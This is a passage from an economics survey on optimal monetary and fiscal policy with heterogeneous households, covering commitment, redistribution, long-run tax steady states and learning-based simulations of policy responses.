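In the open-loop solution, $\theta(0,x)$ is zero at every level of wealth, which is the usual initial condition for a forward-looking constraint, applied to each type. At later dates $\theta$ is generally not zero, and a leader who reset it to zero would choose a different tax. In Nuño's feedback solution, $\theta$ is zero at every date because the leader cannot commit and so has no past promises to keep. The tax condition then requires the social value of extra wealth to be uncorrelated with wealth. The multiplier $\eta$ remains because,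 even without commitment, the leader cannot choose households' consumption.

If $\lambda$ is zero at every date, social and private values coincide and $\theta$ and $\eta$ vanish. The two solutions are then the same, so the plan is time-consistent.

Nuño derives the feedback solution by letting the leader commit for a short interval and then shrinking the interval to zero. Within each interval, the leader takes as given how much households will value each level of wealth at the end. But if the leader left a different wealth distribution, later taxes and prices would change, and so would those values. The generalised Euler equation includes this effect through the slopes $C'(k)$ and $G'(k)$, but Nuño's conditions omit it. The omitted effect is small in each interval but accumulates over many intervals. Nuño calls his proofs "informal" and leaves open whether solutions exist and are unique.

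### Interest rates that redistribute

Nuño and Thomas (2016) used this approach to study monetary policy in a small open economy where households' savings and debts are fixed in nominal terms. Without commitment, the central bank creates inflation to help debtors, who have a higher marginal utility of wealth than creditors. Under commitment, it gradually reduces this inflation because expected inflation is harmful.

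*Optimal Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents* (Dávila and Schaab, 2022) studies a closed economy, where the central bank also affects output and real interest rates. Households face income risk and a borrowing limit, and can trade a single bond. Unions set wages, which are costly to change, and everyone works the same hours. The planner's constraints are the household's value equation and first-order condition, the equation for the distribution of households, the resource constraint, and the unions' forward-looking wage condition.

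A lower interest rate moves income from lenders to borrowers. Suppose that half of the households owe 1 and have a marginal utility of 1.2, while the others are owed 1 and have a marginal utility of 0.8. Cutting the rate by one percentage point gives each borrower 0.012 in utility and costs each lender 0.008. The amounts of money cancel but the utilities do not. Without commitment, the central bank therefore follows the rule

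$$E\left[zu'(c)\right]-\frac{v'(N)}{A}=\Omega\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(a,u'(c)\right),$$

where $z$ is a household's productivity, $a$ its bonds, $v'(N)$ the disutility of work, $A$ output per hour and $\Omega$ a positive number. The left side is the average benefit of more work minus its cost. The covariance is negative because wealthier households have lower marginal utility, so the central bank pushes employment past the point where benefit equals cost.

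When unions expect the central bank to stimulate output, they raise wages, which leads to inflation without the extra output. In Dávila and Schaab's calibration, the central bank's motive to redistribute adds over four times as much inflation as its usual motive, which is to offset the unions' market power. They caution that in richer models, where interest rates also redistribute in other ways, the bias could even be towards deflation.

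With commitment, inflation is zero in the long run. By then the real interest rate depends only on real forces, so the central bank can choose only inflation and the matching nominal interest rate. Inflation does harm and helps nobody. In the planner's equations, the multiplier on the wage condition changes in proportion to inflation, so it can converge only if inflation goes to zero. Multipliers need not converge, as in Judd's capital tax problem, but here the computed path does converge to zero inflation.

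The plan still begins with inflation, because the multipliers on both the wage condition and the value equations start at zero. To remove this temptation from a timeless perspective, Dávila and Schaab add two penalties to the planner's objective, one on initial inflation and one on the initial lifetime utility of each type of household. In their calibration, the second penalty counts gains to indebted households against the planner. It seems odd for a planner who values everyone equally to penalise help for poorer households, but this exactly offsets the incentive to surprise their creditors. (The equation for this penalty in the October 2023 version has a minus sign where the Lagrangian implies a plus, which would move promises in the opposite direction from households.)

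A central bank can follow the plan without calculating thousands of penalties. When there are no shocks, a strict target of zero inflation produces the same policy, because the bank has only one instrument and the target determines how to use it. After a shock, the bank should usually let inflation depart from zero for a while, even when a model with identical households would keep both inflation and the output gap at zero.

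How much redistribution a central bank should attempt depends on what the tax system does. Dávila and Schaab give fiscal policy almost no role. Le Grand, Martin-Baillon and Ragot find that when prices are sticky and the government also sets fiscal policy optimally, the best monetary policy keeps prices stable. The case for redistributive monetary policy therefore applies mostly to governments that do not or cannot redistribute through taxes.

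### Differences in willingness to bear risk

Households also differ in how much of an extra dollar they put into risky assets, and *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* builds its analysis on this difference. Let $s^i$ be agent $i$'s share of total wealth, $R$ the interest rate and $q^i$ the fraction of extra savings that the agent invests in capital. The paper defines *marginal risk capacity* as

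$$-\int\frac{\partial s^i}{\partial R}\,q^i\,di.$$

For example, suppose a one-point rate cut moves 0.5% of all wealth from people who invest 20% of extra savings in capital to people who borrow to invest 150%. Marginal risk capacity is $0.005\times(1.5-0.2)$, or 0.0065. The economy's effective risk aversion falls by 0.65%, so a 6% risk premium falls by about 0.04 percentage points. This formula is exact only when aggregate risk is very small.

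The planner accepts some inflation to move wealth towards risk-tolerant investors, because this lowers the risk premium and encourages investment. If the planner can also tax risky portfolios freely, it uses that tax instead, and monetary policy returns to the usual trade-off between inflation and output. Without commitment, the central bank is tempted to help leveraged investors through surprise inflation. They foresee this and borrow less or demand higher returns, so both inflation and risk premia end up higher.

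The paper's general policy rule contains only current variables, whereas in the earlier example with cost shocks, a committed central bank linked inflation to the change in the output gap because it was keeping past promises. The general rule therefore seems to describe the trade-off at one date better than it describes commitment. The evidence about the whole plan comes from the numerical solution.

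That solution covers the full range of wealth distributions. When risk-tolerant investors own less than about 10% of wealth, redistribution matters too little for rate cuts to have much effect on risk premia. The Ramsey planner acts early to keep the economy from reaching this point. Its policy raises welfare by 0.13% of permanent consumption compared with a standard interest-rate rule. A simple rule that also responds to these investors' wealth share and the expected return on stocks achieves 85% of the gain.

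### Whether taxes settle in the long run

Fiscal policy in such economies seems to need a multiplier for every household, but Auclert, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Long-Run Fiscal Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, reduce the problem to one constraint per date. They first solve the households' problem for any path of interest rates and after-tax wages. Adding up the answers gives total savings $A_t$ and labour $N_t$ as functions of the two paths. Output equals labour, and the government taxes labour and borrows to pay for spending $G$. Its budget is

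$$G+(1+r_t)A_{t-1}=A_t+(1-w_t)N_t,$$

where $w_t$ is what a worker keeps from each unit produced. The functions already contain every household's first-order condition, so this budget is the only constraint left. In exchange, the modeller must compute how savings and labour at each date respond to prices at every other date.

Auclert and colleagues look for a *Ramsey steady state*, a constant policy to which the Ramsey plan converges. They test each candidate by raising the interest rate and the labour tax together so that total utility stays the same, then checking whether this frees any resources, which it should not at a steady state. The change leads households to hold more government debt, which lets the government borrow cheaply because households value safe savings. It also moves income from workers to savers, which on its own lowers total utility because savers need the income less,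 and it changes labour supply.

Surprisingly, households that expect a higher tax start working more up to 30 years before it, to make up for the lost income. They work less in the year of the tax, but the earlier increase outweighs this in present value. With log utility and a conventional calibration to the United States, the experiment frees resources whatever the tax. No Ramsey steady state exists, and the results suggest that labour taxes approach 100% while consumption falls towards zero.

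The table shows what happens under other assumptions. Each row changes the baseline as described.

| Assumption | Labour tax at a candidate steady state |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None exists |
| Much less income risk | Close to 100% |
| Hours hardly respond to wages | About 99% |
| Households less willing to shift consumption over time | Above 90% |
| Extreme income inequality | About 70% or about 95% |
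| Planner's discount factor 1.3% above households' | 73% |
| Same more patient planner, economy with capital | 46% |

Optimal taxes are also moderate if people do not work more when they become poorer, as several earlier studies assumed. Otherwise the planner's patience matters most. In the baseline, the annual discount factor is 0.897, so utility 50 years from now gets only 0.4% of the weight of utility today. As in Judd's economy, a planner can accept very bad outcomes in the distant future to benefit people alive today.

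Auclert and colleagues test necessary conditions and do not compute the path from today, so they have strong evidence against a moderate steady state but no proof that consumption falls to zero. They also suspect that real people respond less to taxes decades away than the model assumes, which would weaken or eliminate the main force behind the result.

Other researchers agree that a steady state may not exist, but they disagree about the conditions. Chien and Wen (2022), in *The Ramsey Steady-State Conundrum in Heterogeneous-Agent Economies*, conclude that no steady state exists when the curvature of utility, $\sigma$, is at least 1, whereas Auclert and colleagues find exceptions. Le Grand and Ragot (2025), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy with Heterogeneous Agents and Capital*, show that the long-run capital tax can be positive when borrowing limits bind occasionally, but that whether such an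 outcome exists depends on the utility function.

### Taxes and transfers without commitment

*Time-Consistent Taxation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Jang, 2023) compares governments with and without commitment in an economy with uninsurable income risk, calibrated to the United States. The government taxes labour and capital income at one flat rate, balances its budget every period and gives everyone the same transfer. A government without commitment chooses the tax and transfer for the next period only. The table shows changes from the initial economy.

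| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax rate | +16 points | +2 points |
| Transfers, as a share of initial GDP | +9.2 points | +4.7 points |
| Welfare, in consumption | +2.19% | +0.57% |

With a balanced budget, a tax rise of 2 points cannot by itself pay for extra transfers of 4.7% of GDP, so the changes from the initial economy must also come from a larger tax base. The difference between the two governments is easier to interpret.

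Higher taxes and transfers help poorer households immediately. They also raise wages at first, because people cut their hours faster than the capital stock shrinks. Later, capital becomes scarce and wages fall, which hurts the same households. A committed government accepts the later losses for the earlier gains. A government that took over later would face only the remaining losses and would cut taxes. Households would expect the cut, so they would save and work more from the start, and the committed plan would no longer work as intended.

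In *Redistribution and Government Commitment*, Jang (2025) again finds that commitment supports large long-term taxes and transfers but lowers long-run welfare, this time with taxes on labour income.

### Learning how followers respond

Jang finds the committed policy by describing the tax path with a limited number of parameters and searching for their best values. This method avoids the planner's multipliers but still requires solving each household's problem. Other researchers also drop the household's first-order condition and instead simulate the followers, who find good responses by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and more often repeats those that earned a higher reward.

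Simulation can handle tax brackets, all-or-nothing choices and trade between individuals, which are hard to write as smooth equations. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained workers and a tax-setting planner together in a simulated economy where workers gather materials, trade and build houses. In a simple one-period version, the planner learned the tax that economic theory recommends. In the full version, its taxes achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than standard tax formulas, even though the workers learned to game the tax system.

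These methods don't guarantee that the followers are responding as well as they can, and even small errors matter more to the leader than to the follower. At a tax of 1/2, the best effort for the worker from the opening example is 0.5, which gives a payoff of 0.125. If training stops when the payoff is within 1% of this, effort can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The worker's payoff is nearly flat around the best effort, but revenue is not, so revenue can be wrong by up to 10%.

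A more serious error arises if the leader and followers learn at the same time. Suppose the leader judges each tax increase after seeing only a fraction $s$ of the eventual fall in effort. It stops raising the tax $t$ when effort $x$ equals $st$. Effort eventually reaches $1-t$, so the tax settles at $1/(1+s)$.

| Share of the response the leader observes | Tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.250 |
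| 80% | 56% | 0.247 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the leader treats effort as fixed, as the naive government does. The leader can find a Stackelberg solution only if the followers have time to adapt fully to each policy before the leader evaluates it.

More training does not help if followers improve only in small steps. In Mirrlees's example, a follower that starts near the lower peak will climb it and stay there, so the simulation would show the leader's planned loss instead of the much larger actual loss. Learning can therefore repeat the main error of the first-order approach, and the modeller has no equations to help reveal it.

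Recent work replaces trained followers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulate up to 100 workers, each with a persona based on US census data, and a language-model planner that proposes tax brackets. They report that the planner comes close to a Stackelberg equilibrium and achieves higher welfare than a standard tax formula. That equilibrium depends on how the simulated workers respond, so the result is useful for real tax policy only if they adjust their hours to taxes as people do. Comparing their responses with those economists have measured after actual tax changes would test this.

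The earlier test of a planned response also works for learned responses, except that the modeller trains a new follower from many starting points while holding the other followers' behaviour fixed. If the new follower does no better, training may still have missed a better response. In small cases, the modeller can find out whether one exists by solving the follower's problem exactly.
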